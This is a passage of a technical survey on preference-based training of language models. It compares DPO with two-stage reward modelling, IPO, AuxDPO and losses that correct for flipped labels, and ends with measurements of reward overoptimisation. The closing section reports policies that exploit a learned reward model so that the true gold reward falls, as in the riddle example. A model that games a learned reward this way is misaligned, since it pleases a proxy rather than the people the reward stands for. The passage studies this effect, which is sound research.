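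The two routes can also produce the same wrong answer. If the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies, both routes minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they return the same policy, even from a small or noisy dataset. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove versions of this result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). Random label flips alone therefore give neither route an advantage. In the three-answer example, flips move DPO's policy back towards the reference policy exactly as far as they move the two-stage policy.

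### IPO and one-sided labels

DPO has the same weakness as an ordinary reward fit when one answer wins every comparison of a pair. In the earlier dataset where C wins its only comparison with A by luck, DPO trained to convergence moves all the probability to C. A larger β doesn't help, because no finite penalty can offset an infinite implicit reward. A two-stage learner can at least cap its rewards before training the policy.

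Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Let g be the implicit reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. The loss for one label is:

(g − ½)²

The loss for a win is now lowest at a margin of ½ and rises if the margin is larger. If a beats b with probability p, each label pulls the margin towards ½ with probability p and towards −½ otherwise, so the best margin for that pair alone is p − ½, which stays between −½ and ½ however one-sided the labels are. Shi and colleagues give the same best margin for a version of IPO that samples new pairs during training.

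In the example with one lucky win, if A wins 73.1% of its comparisons with B, IPO with β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.48 instead of 1. IPO still ranks C first, and how much it limits the effect of the lucky win depends on β. With β = 0.1, C's probability is above 0.99.

The bounded target also changes the meaning of β. With unlimited labels, rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and equal numbers of comparisons, IPO spaces the implicit rewards 0.20 apart instead of 1. At β = 1, its policy's average reward is 1.14, compared with 1.58 for DPO, and it matches DPO's policy only when its β is lowered to about 0.20. Comparing the two methods at the same β can therefore be misleading.

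Uniform label flips have a simpler effect on IPO than on DPO. They multiply every p − ½ by 1 − 2ε, so every target shrinks by the same proportion. With unlimited labels, multiplying β by 1 − 2ε restores the policy that clean labels would give, whatever the rewards are. For DPO, no single β could do this when the rewards were 10, 1 and 0. The experimenter still has to know the flip rate. (Other methods correct the DPO loss itself for flips.)

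### A policy that can't fit all the preferences

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it can't represent every policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that when the model can't represent the best policy, DPO picks the closest available fit to the win rates, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data, even with unlimited labels. Pukdee and colleagues found the same rule for reward models, but DPO's fit is already the final policy, so there is no second stage that could choose a better one.

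Their example has three options, which we again call A, B and C, with rewards equivalent to 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ. It gives A, B and C probabilities in the ratio e^(−θ) : e^θ : 1, so it can raise B's probability only by lowering A's. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. In the first test, the data contain 5 comparisons of A with B, 5 of A with C and 50 of B with C. In the second, they contain 10 of each.

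| Comparisons (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Method | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.969 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.199 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

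With the unequal counts, DPO makes the best option the least likely, and its policy gets less reward than the starting policy. IPO has the same problem to a lesser degree. With equal counts, both methods make A the most likely option and improve on the starting policy.

More labels in the same proportions wouldn't help. The reported DPO and IPO policies are the ones that exact Bradley–Terry win rates produce at β = 1, so the number of comparisons for each pair affects the result only as a relative weight. The failure begins when B–C comparisons are about 3.6 times as common as each of the others.

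This happens because the policy can represent only some combinations of rewards. At β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −θ, θ and 0, up to a constant. If we plot the three rewards as a point in space, these combinations form a line. The true rewards lie off that line, and DPO projects them onto it. Every point on the line that puts B above C also puts B above A. The B–C labels pull θ up and the other labels pull it down, so the more common pair determines which way θ moves.

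Two-stage training avoids this failure if its reward model can represent all three rewards. It learns the rewards correctly, then searches for the θ that maximises the penalised objective. At β = 1, this θ is about −1 and gives an average reward of about 1.42. With a correct reward, the resulting policy can't have a lower average reward than the starting policy, because the search can always choose the starting policy at no penalty.

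### The AuxDPO repair

AuxDPO, which Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the data. Training can use these numbers to fit labels that the policy can't. Without restrictions, they could fit all the labels and leave the policy with nothing to learn, so AuxDPO allows only adjustments that, to a first approximation, wouldn't change the best policy parameters if added to the true reward.

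In the three-option example, the adjustments can move A and B up or down together relative to C. This can resolve the conflict over C, but only θ can change the difference between A and B. The true difference is 1 and the policy's is −2θ, so θ settles at −0.5 whatever the counts are.

The approximation is accurate when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference. At β = 1 it isn't very accurate, so AuxDPO earns 1.20 instead of the 1.42 that exact two-stage training would reach. The paper's guarantee covers only sufficiently large β.

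Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks and trained the models either on data from the same benchmark or on a separate preference dataset. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all 12 combinations. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.4% on the question set MMLU-Pro before this training. After training on the separate preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

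These tests have no hidden reward, so they don't show that DPO reversed any preferences or that AuxDPO helped by preventing reversals. AuxDPO's extra numbers might have helped by absorbing noisy labels, for example. Its advantage was large when the researchers trained only a small part of the model, which fits their explanation. But only the three-option example shows reward falling below that of the starting policy with unlimited correct labels.

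### Which route wins under each limitation

Shi and colleagues compare fitting a reward first with training the policy directly when the reward model, the policy, or both can't represent their targets. They assume unlimited labels and score each policy on the penalised objective, using the hidden reward.

| Reward model can represent the hidden reward | Policy model can represent the best policy | Result |
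|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both models have the same limits | Both routes give the same policy |
| No | No, and one model is more flexible | Either route can win |

One small example shows both kinds of advantage. Two options have a reward of 1 and a third has a reward of 0, but the model's features place the third option exactly halfway between the other two. A model restricted to these features can't rank both good options above the bad one, because raising one above it puts the other below it.

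In the first case, only the policy has this restriction, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1. The two good options are equally good, so DPO keeps them equally likely, and the halfway rule then makes the bad option just as likely. DPO therefore stays at the reference policy, with an objective of 0.67. Two-stage training learns the correct rewards, and its policy then avoids the bad option by nearly always choosing the same good option, which gives an objective of 0.89.

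When only the reward model has the restriction, it gives all three options the same reward, so two-stage training leaves the reference policy unchanged at 0.67. DPO can represent the best policy and reaches 0.96.

Online DPO collects labels on new answers from the current policy during training. Shi and colleagues show that it can beat ordinary DPO and two-stage training when the reward model and the policy have the same limits, because the new pairs show where the current policy goes wrong. They also give an example in which only the policy is too limited and online DPO ends at the same poor policy as ordinary DPO. They checked both examples numerically.

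They then tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using another trained model as the gold reward model. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Over three runs per setting, two-stage training did better than online DPO when the policy was limited, and online DPO did better when the reward model was limited. In the limited-policy test, two-stage training used the gold reward model in place of a learned one, so it had no reward-fitting errors. The results support the pattern in the table, but they don't show which limitation is more common in practice.

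### The effect of limited data

With few labels, the route that has the simpler function to learn may have an advantage. A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, the best policy already has to take account of how good the possible continuations are. For a two-token answer, it multiplies the reference probability of each first token y₁ by:

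E[exp(r(y₁, y₂)/β)]

The average is over the second tokens y₂ that the reference policy would write. A simple reward can therefore require complicated first-token probabilities.

Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers where this matters. Each token has d features, but only k of the first token's features directly affect the reward, where k is much smaller than d. The learner already knows the weights for the second token. After n comparisons, a reward learner that favours weights of zero estimates the reward gaps with a mean squared error of at most about √(k log d/n). The error of DPO's implicit reward is at least about d/n, because the value of the possible second tokens depends on many features of the first.

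Suppose d = 1,000 and k = 5, and ignore the unknown constants. With 1,000 comparisons, the reward learner's upper bound is 0.19 and DPO's lower bound is 1. With 10,000, they are 0.06 and 0.10. After about 29,000, DPO's lower bound falls below the reward learner's upper bound, so the theorem no longer shows an advantage for either route. The result is limited to small samples and depends on a reward learner designed to find sparse rewards.

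In tests with GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward fitting did better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. This result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test its explanation, because nobody knows whether the reward behind those labels is sparse.

An earlier comparison, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studies linear rewards with d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to a normalising constant. When the models can represent the hidden reward and the best policy, and the data cover the features well, the shortfalls on the penalised objective grow as:

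- √(d_R/n) for two-stage training, ignoring logarithmic factors
- d_P/(βn) for DPO

If the reward and the policy each have 100 features and β = 0.1, the two expressions are equal at 10,000 comparisons, and DPO's is smaller beyond that. If policies are judged on hidden reward alone, without the penalty, both bounds gain a term proportional to β. The best β for DPO is then about √(d_P/n), which gives a shortfall of about the same size. The bounds then differ only in the number of features, so two-stage training has the better bound if rewards need fewer features than policies do.

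The different powers of n are less informative than they look. If rewards and policies use the same features, both routes fit the same logistic regression and return the same policy, except for any differences caused by limits on the size of the weights. Shi and colleagues note that the two routes need the same number of samples in this case. Zhao and colleagues' results show that two-stage training can also achieve a shortfall proportional to 1/n under a KL penalty.

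Nika and colleagues also consider a hidden reward that no linear function represents exactly. If the best linear reward is within e of the true one for every answer, two-stage training can have up to 2e of extra shortfall, which more labels don't remove. DPO's extra shortfall is at most the smaller of 2e and a multiple of β KL(π_θ ‖ π*), where π_θ is the best policy in the restricted class and π* is the best policy overall.

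They suggest that DPO can shrink this term by lowering β as the data grow, if the divergence stays bounded. But β times the divergence equals the amount by which π_θ falls short of π* on the penalised objective. This shortfall disappears only if the restricted class contains nearly optimal policies at small β, which is again the case of a weak reward model and a capable policy.

### Judging and generating

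A reward model and a policy often start from the same language model, so neither has an obvious advantage in what it can represent. A reward model also can't add information to the labels, and answers sampled from the policy contain no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues ask why training with a reward model still tends to do better than training the policy directly.

Their explanation is that judging an answer can be simpler than generating a good one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they could represent complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the first stage will probably find a simple reward that fits the labels. The second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for such rewards, while DPO searches among all the policies the model can represent.

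To test this, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared each summary with one written by a person. To keep the training loss the same, they used DPO in both routes. In the reward-first route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original labels ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the share of wins was:

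| Training | Wins against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.2% |
| One pass of DPO on the original labels | 49.7% |
| Two passes of DPO on the original labels | 52.2% |
| Reward-first training from the starting model | 56.1% |
| Reward-first training after one pass of DPO | 59.3% |

The third and fifth rows have the same number of training steps, as do the second and fourth, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. In another test, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

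The explanation also predicts that the advantage disappears when judging is no simpler than generating. With two-word summaries, reward-first training after DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another experiment, the hidden reward was word overlap with a reference summary that the learner couldn't see. A perfect judge would need to know the reference, and could then generate the best summary by copying it. There, DPO scored 0.354 and reward-first training 0.352.

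This evidence comes from real language models, unlike most of the examples in which one route strictly beats the other. But shortening the summaries or changing the reward alters more than the relative difficulty of judging and generating. For example, two-word summaries might leave less room for improvement. Swamy and colleagues also tested five other explanations and found evidence against each as a full account, though they say the explanations are hard to rule out completely.

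## Training losses that correct for wrong labels

Flipped labels shrink the reward gaps learned with the logistic loss, and when data is sparse, they can cause a bad answer to rank first. Researchers have proposed many replacements for this loss, each based on an assumption about which labels are wrong.

Let g be the learned reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. For DPO, g is the gap in implicit reward. The ordinary loss for one label is ℓ(g) = −log σ(g). If the label were reversed, the loss would be ℓ(−g), which equals ℓ(g) + g.

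### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. Its use with DPO dates from 2023, under the name conservative DPO. The loss is:

(1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g) = ℓ(g) + εg

The extra term penalises large gaps. With ε = 0.1, the loss for a single label is lowest at a gap of 2.20. In the earlier dataset where C wins its only comparison with A by luck, C's lead would therefore stop growing at 2.20.

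Smoothing protects against overconfidence in a few labels, but it doesn't undo flips, and it makes the shrinkage they cause worse. If an answer wins a share q of the recorded comparisons with another, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model predicts ε + (1 − 2ε)q, the win rate that a second round of flips would produce. For a hidden gap of 2 and a flip rate of 0.2, the model learns a gap of 0.99 with the ordinary loss and 0.56 with smoothing at ε = 0.2.

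### Subtracting the reversed label

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the loss of the reversed label instead of adding it. Their robust DPO loss is:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)]/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ(g) − εg/(1 − 2ε)

The method assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of being flipped, and that ε is below one-half.

To see why this works, let L be the ordinary loss for the label before any flip, and L′ the loss for its reverse. With probability 1 − ε the label survives, and the robust loss is [(1 − ε)L − εL′]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε it is flipped, and L and L′ change places. The average is:

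{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L − εL′] + ε[(1 − ε)L′ − εL]}/(1 − 2ε)

The L′ terms cancel, and L is left with the factor (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so the average is exactly L. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the model scores the original winner 1 point higher. The ordinary losses are then 0.313 for the original label and 1.313 for its reverse. The robust loss is −0.02 if the label survives and 1.65 if it is flipped, which averages to 0.313.

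The correction makes individual labels noisier. The robust losses for the surviving and the flipped label differ by g/(1 − 2ε), so flips give the loss a variance of:

ε(1 − ε)g²/(1 − 2ε)²

At a gap of 1, the variance is 0.14 for a flip rate of 10%, 0.44 for 20%, 6.0 for 40% and 24.75 for 45%. It grows without limit as the flip rate ε approaches 0.5, because the labels carry almost no information and the loss magnifies what little remains. According to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO with clean labels, which is the same factor as for a single nearly tied pair.

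Sparse data cause a further problem. The ordinary loss flattens out once the model agrees strongly with a label, but the robust loss keeps falling at a rate of at least ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 for ε = 0.2. If a pair has only one label, training therefore keeps widening its gap without limit. Language datasets usually have one label per pair, so only early stopping or limits on what the model can represent keep the gaps finite. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the policy's parameters are bounded.

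### A wrong guess of the flip rate

Nobody knows the flip rate of human labels, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. If the learner assumes a flip rate e, the robust loss for a pair with recorded win rate q is lowest when:

σ(g) = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, no finite gap is large enough. With a true flip rate of 0.2 and unlimited labels for each pair, the learned gaps are:

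| Assumed flip rate | Hidden gap 1 | Hidden gap 2 | Hidden gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.83 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.10 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | no limit | no limit |

Underestimating the rate of wrong labels leaves the reward gaps partly shrunk, which a lower β can partly offset. Overestimating it is more dangerous because it inflates the largest gaps most, and the KL penalty doesn't restrain a policy trained on an unlimited gap.

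A newer loss is supposed to remove this danger. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use the following loss for reward models, and the same loss with implicit rewards for DPO:

−log[(e^g + a)/(e^g + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε)

Apart from a constant, this equals −log[(1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g)], the negative log-probability of the recorded label, accounting for flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered that loss and rejected it because its average over flips isn't the clean loss. But the location of the minimum matters more than the average value, and with unlimited labels and the right ε, both losses are lowest at the true gaps.

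The two losses respond very differently to a label that looks wrong. The table shows how strongly one label pulls the gap towards the recorded winner when ε = 0.2:

| Loss | Model favours the recorded loser by 6 | Model favours the recorded winner by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Label smoothing | 0.798 | −0.198 |
| Robust DPO | 1.331 | 0.336 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.007 | 0.002 |

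When a label appears wrong because it strongly contradicts the model's prediction, Robust DPO adjusts the model even more than the ordinary loss does. It relies on the correct labels to cancel the error. Wang and colleagues' loss gives such a label almost no weight. This makes training steadier, but if the model starts out confidently wrong, the labels that could correct it also get almost no weight.

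Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm if the better answer always won before the flips, so that only the order needs to be recovered. Bradley–Terry labels don't meet this condition. With Bradley–Terry labels, the new loss has its minimum at the same gaps as robust DPO, so the table of wrong guesses applies unchanged to the new loss.

### Outliers and reweighting

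Other methods don't need a flip rate. R3M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose, treats wrong labels as rare outliers. It gives each label its own correction δ, which can't be negative, and charges a price λ for using it:

−log σ(g + δ) + λδ

Training alternates between updating the corrections and updating the reward model. The best δ for a label raises g + δ to log(1/λ − 1), or is zero if g is already above that level. This caps each label's pull on the reward model at λ. With λ = 0.5, R3M corrects every label that contradicts the model, so a flipped label on an obvious pair pulls with a strength of 0.5 instead of nearly 1.

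R3M's error bound contains the term s/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels and n is the total number of labels. This term shrinks to zero only if s grows more slowly than n, so it doesn't vanish when labels are flipped at a fixed rate. The theorem also sets the penalty on corrections to the equivalent of λ = 1. At that level, any correction would add more to the penalty than it removes from the loss, so every δ is zero and the fit is the ordinary one. The theorem therefore shows that a few outliers do limited damage to an ordinary fit, but it doesn't show that R3M reduces that damage.

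Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, changes the weights of the labels instead. A parameter β′, separate from the KL penalty strength, controls the loss:

−β′ log(average of σ(g)^(1/β′))

Each label's weight is proportional to σ(g)^(1/β′), so labels that are improbable under the model count for less. At the default β′ = 1, if the gap is 4, a label that agrees with it gets about 55 times the weight of one that contradicts it. A very large β′ gives ordinary DPO. This weighting relies on the model's current preferences being good enough to identify the wrong labels.

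This preserves the order of the answers but not the sizes of the gaps. Suppose one answer wins 73% of the recorded comparisons with another. At β′ = 1, the loss is lowest when 0.73σ(g) + 0.27(1 − σ(g)) is highest, which requires σ(g) = 1. The gap g therefore grows without limit, as it would for a 55% win rate. Uniform flips can't change which answer has the majority, so they don't change this solution, though real training stops long before reaching it.

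### Estimating whether each label was flipped

A learner with a reward estimate and a flip rate can calculate how likely each label is to be wrong. Let p be the probability that the model gives the recorded label before flips. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label was flipped is:

ε(1 − p)/[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

With ε = 0.2, the probability that a label was flipped is 20% for a pair the model considers tied, and 93% if the label contradicts a learned reward gap of 4. The learner can then replace the label with a soft one, which in the second case gives the recorded winner a 7% chance of being the original winner. This posterior correction has the same gradient as Wang and colleagues' loss.

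A simpler approach is to discard suspicious labels. Bukharin and colleagues write that RIME, a 2024 method for preference-based reinforcement learning, filters labels by confidence. Such filters depend on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise wrong labels.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that annotation errors depend on what people are reading. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), therefore estimates a separate flip probability ε for each label. It predicts ε with a logistic regression on the two answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards. For each of these features, the regression uses the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them. The loss is still −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)], but ε now varies by example. A label has no effect when ε is 0.5, and it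 counts as evidence for the recorded loser when ε is above 0.5. After a warm-up period, training alternates between the regression and the language model.

The regression has to be this restricted because the reward would be impossible to recover if the flip rate were free to take any value. A recorded win rate of 63.9% could come from a reward gap of 0.57 with no flips, a gap of 1 with 20% flips or a gap of 1.71 with 30% flips. FA-DPO can separate these cases only if the flip rate depends on its features in a regular way. It uses the absolute difference in length, so it can learn that people make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not that their mistakes favour the longer answer.

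### Tests with added flips

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on a version of GPT-2 that completed film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the hidden reward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for robust DPO, matching DPO trained on clean labels. When they trained a reward model first, the average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss. Smoothing lowered the reward in DPO but raised it when a reward model was trained first, so its value seems to depend on the rest of the training procedure.

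Wu and colleagues used about 170,000 dialogues with human labels and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They measured the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out human labels, and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one people had chosen (the win rate). These were their results in 2024:

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
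|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63% | 55.23% | 54.36% | 49.00% |
| Label smoothing | 63.48% | 55.31% | 51.46% | 45.68% |
| Robust DPO | 64.37% | 57.11% | 52.15% | 53.54% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22% | 58.83% | 56.67% | 61.65% |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at both noise levels, but flipping labels still lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for DPO. Most of its lead was present before noise was added. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels contain errors. That is plausible, but a different loss could also help for reasons unrelated to noise. The win rates are harder to interpret because robust DPO and Dr. DPO both scored higher with 40% of the labels flipped. At that noise level, Dr. DPO's policy had a slightly smaller KL divergence than DPO's (7.96 against 8.32), so its advantage did not come from moving further from the reference policy.

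### The price of robustness

A method that allows for wrong labels also learns less from correct ones. DPO-PRO, from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), is an example. It starts from a soft label q, such as the share of votes for an answer, and assumes that the true share could be anywhere within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q. It then trains on the value in this range that most contradicts the model's current preference. A larger ρ allows for more error in the label.

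With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO treats a 75% majority as 61% once the model agrees with it. If the majority is below about 65%, the range includes one-half and the best gap is zero, so DPO-PRO treats the pair as a tie. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1 and the range has no width, so the method is the same as DPO.

DPO-PRO doesn't restore the preference strength that flipped labels remove. With 30% of preferences flipped, a unanimous vote becomes 70%. DPO then learns a reward gap of 0.85 for that pair, while DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 learns only 0.22, so any advantage DPO-PRO has under noise must come from this caution.

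Kim and colleagues tested this on a reward-design task from a maternal health programme in India, where staff can phone only some of the enrolled mothers each week. A language model with 8 billion parameters receives an instruction about whom to prioritise and writes a reward function. A planning algorithm turns the function into a calling policy. The training data covered 190 instructions and 9,500 pairs of reward functions. GPT-4o-mini compared the outcomes of each pair ten times, and its votes became the soft labels. The win rates against policies from the training data were:

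| Added flips | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

DPO-PRO trailed DPO by almost 20 points without noise and led by almost 19 when 30% of the labels were flipped. But both robust methods did much better with noisy labels than with clean ones, which resistance to noise can't explain. The paper doesn't report error bars or the number of test instructions, so chance may account for part of the pattern. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so a model that learned its quirks would score well. The Dr. DPO results are doubtful too, because Kim and colleagues' formula for that method has the opposite sign to Wu and colleagues' and gives extra weight to improbable labels. If Kim and colleagues' code follows their formula, they tested a different method.

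Kim and colleagues found much smaller differences in their second test, on a general dataset called UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the soft labels and judged the answers. Without noise, DPO won 29.8% of comparisons, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 won 27.2%, and DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.008 won 32.6%. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO won 28.2%, more than any version of DPO-PRO, although the paper states that DPO-PRO did best at all noise levels on this measure. With 60% flipped, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 won 24.1% and DPO won 21.8%. Most labels then favour the worse answer, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage.

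### When the noise matches the correction

In most of these tests, the experimenter flips labels uniformly at random, which is the kind of noise robust DPO assumes. Such a test can confirm that the algebra works and that training is stable, but not that the correction works on labels from people, whose errors may follow a different pattern.

Correcting for label noise with the right average flip rate can give a worse reward estimate than not correcting. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators reverse 30% of the labels for A–B and B–C but none for A–C. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the overall flip rate is 20%. The true spacing between adjacent answers is 1, but the ordinary fit gives 0.71 and robust DPO with ε = 0.2 gives 1.58, an error about twice as large. Robust DPO overestimates the A–C gap because it corrects for a 20% flip rate on that pair,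 where no labels are wrong.

FA-DPO could represent this pattern, because its flip probability can depend on the size of the implicit reward gap. Xu and colleagues therefore answer the objection by learning the pattern from the data instead of fixing it in advance. This needs fewer assumptions than a uniform rate, but a test still favors the method if the experimenter generates flips from the same features that the method uses. The gap is also computed from the model being trained, so an early mistake about the reward can distort the estimated flip rates. A stronger test would generate flips from something the regression doesn't include, such as a preference for longer answers.

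Bukharin and colleagues came closer to such a test on three simulated robots, with ten runs per setting. They tested three kinds of labeling error: Bradley–Terry errors, too much weight on the end of a clip, and flipped labels on the pairs with the largest reward gaps. R3M assumes that outliers are rare, which doesn't describe the first two well. R3M still beat the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 settings, though often by less than the variation between runs. On a four-legged robot with τ = 2, it raised the average return from 67% to 85% of what training on the true reward achieved. But when the annotator reversed the labels on the quarter of pairs with the largest reward gaps, a two-legged runner reached only 21% with R3M and 9% without it.

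Another approach is to test on the human labels as they are. In Bukharin and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers to 800 prompts with those of the model before preference training. R3M won 64.1% of comparisons on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries, against 59.9% and 57.7% for DPO. R3M corrected 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude disagreed with those labels more often than with the rest. Discarding doubtful labels and retraining did slightly better than R3M on summaries (62.6%) but worse than DPO on dialogue (55.1%).

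Robust DPO also improved on DPO with unaltered dialogue labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the win rate by 45.8% over the starting model, and robust DPO raised it by 51.2%. Assuming a positive flip rate enlarges the learned gaps even when every label is correct, which acts like a weaker KL penalty. The gain could come from this effect, so it doesn't establish that a tenth of the labels are wrong.

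## How true reward rises and falls as the learned reward is optimised

Even the best correction for wrong labels leaves some error in the learned reward, and the damage depends on how hard the policy optimises that reward. In the earlier example with the overrated answer D, weakening the KL penalty first raised the average hidden reward from 1.07 to 1.57, then lowered it to 0.08. Experiments with language models have measured the same rise and fall.

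### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, wrote answers to a broad range of instructions. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters then compared the answers in pairs and always picked the one it scored higher, so the 100,000 comparisons contained no noise. The researchers also tried drawing labels at random, but this gave noisier results. They trained the learned reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

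They optimised each learned reward separately with best-of-N and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers from the policy and repeatedly makes small changes to the policy to favour the high-scoring ones. To make the results comparable, they shifted every reward so that the starting policy's average reward was zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

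One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, a learned reward model of 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With N = 100, it chose an answer about a tornado. The learned reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold reward fell to −0.34. With N = 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55. Because results for a single prompt vary this erratically, the researchers averaged over many prompts.

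### How far best-of-N moves from the reference policy

To plot gold reward against the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues needed the KL divergence of best-of-N. A short calculation gives it if every answer is rare and no two answers tie. Let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-N chooses that answer when it is among the N draws and the other N − 1 all score lower, so its probability is N u^(N−1) times what it was. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers, or log N + (N − 1) E[log u]. For the best of N draws, log u averages −1/N, so:

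KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N = 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. It is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Each further 2.3 nats takes about ten times as many answers, so reaching large divergences with best-of-N is impractical.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. In the three-answer example, the formula gives 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 3.62 for N = 100, but the true values are 0.56 and 1.10.

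The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. For N = 1,000, it is accurate to within 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above about 5 in a billion. Long answers are usually rarer than that, but a short one such as "A sponge" may not be.

### Two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward R closely followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

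- Best-of-N: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the learned reward model. (The original paper calls them α and β, but β already stands for the penalty strength here.) A larger a makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger b makes it turn down sooner. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
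|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

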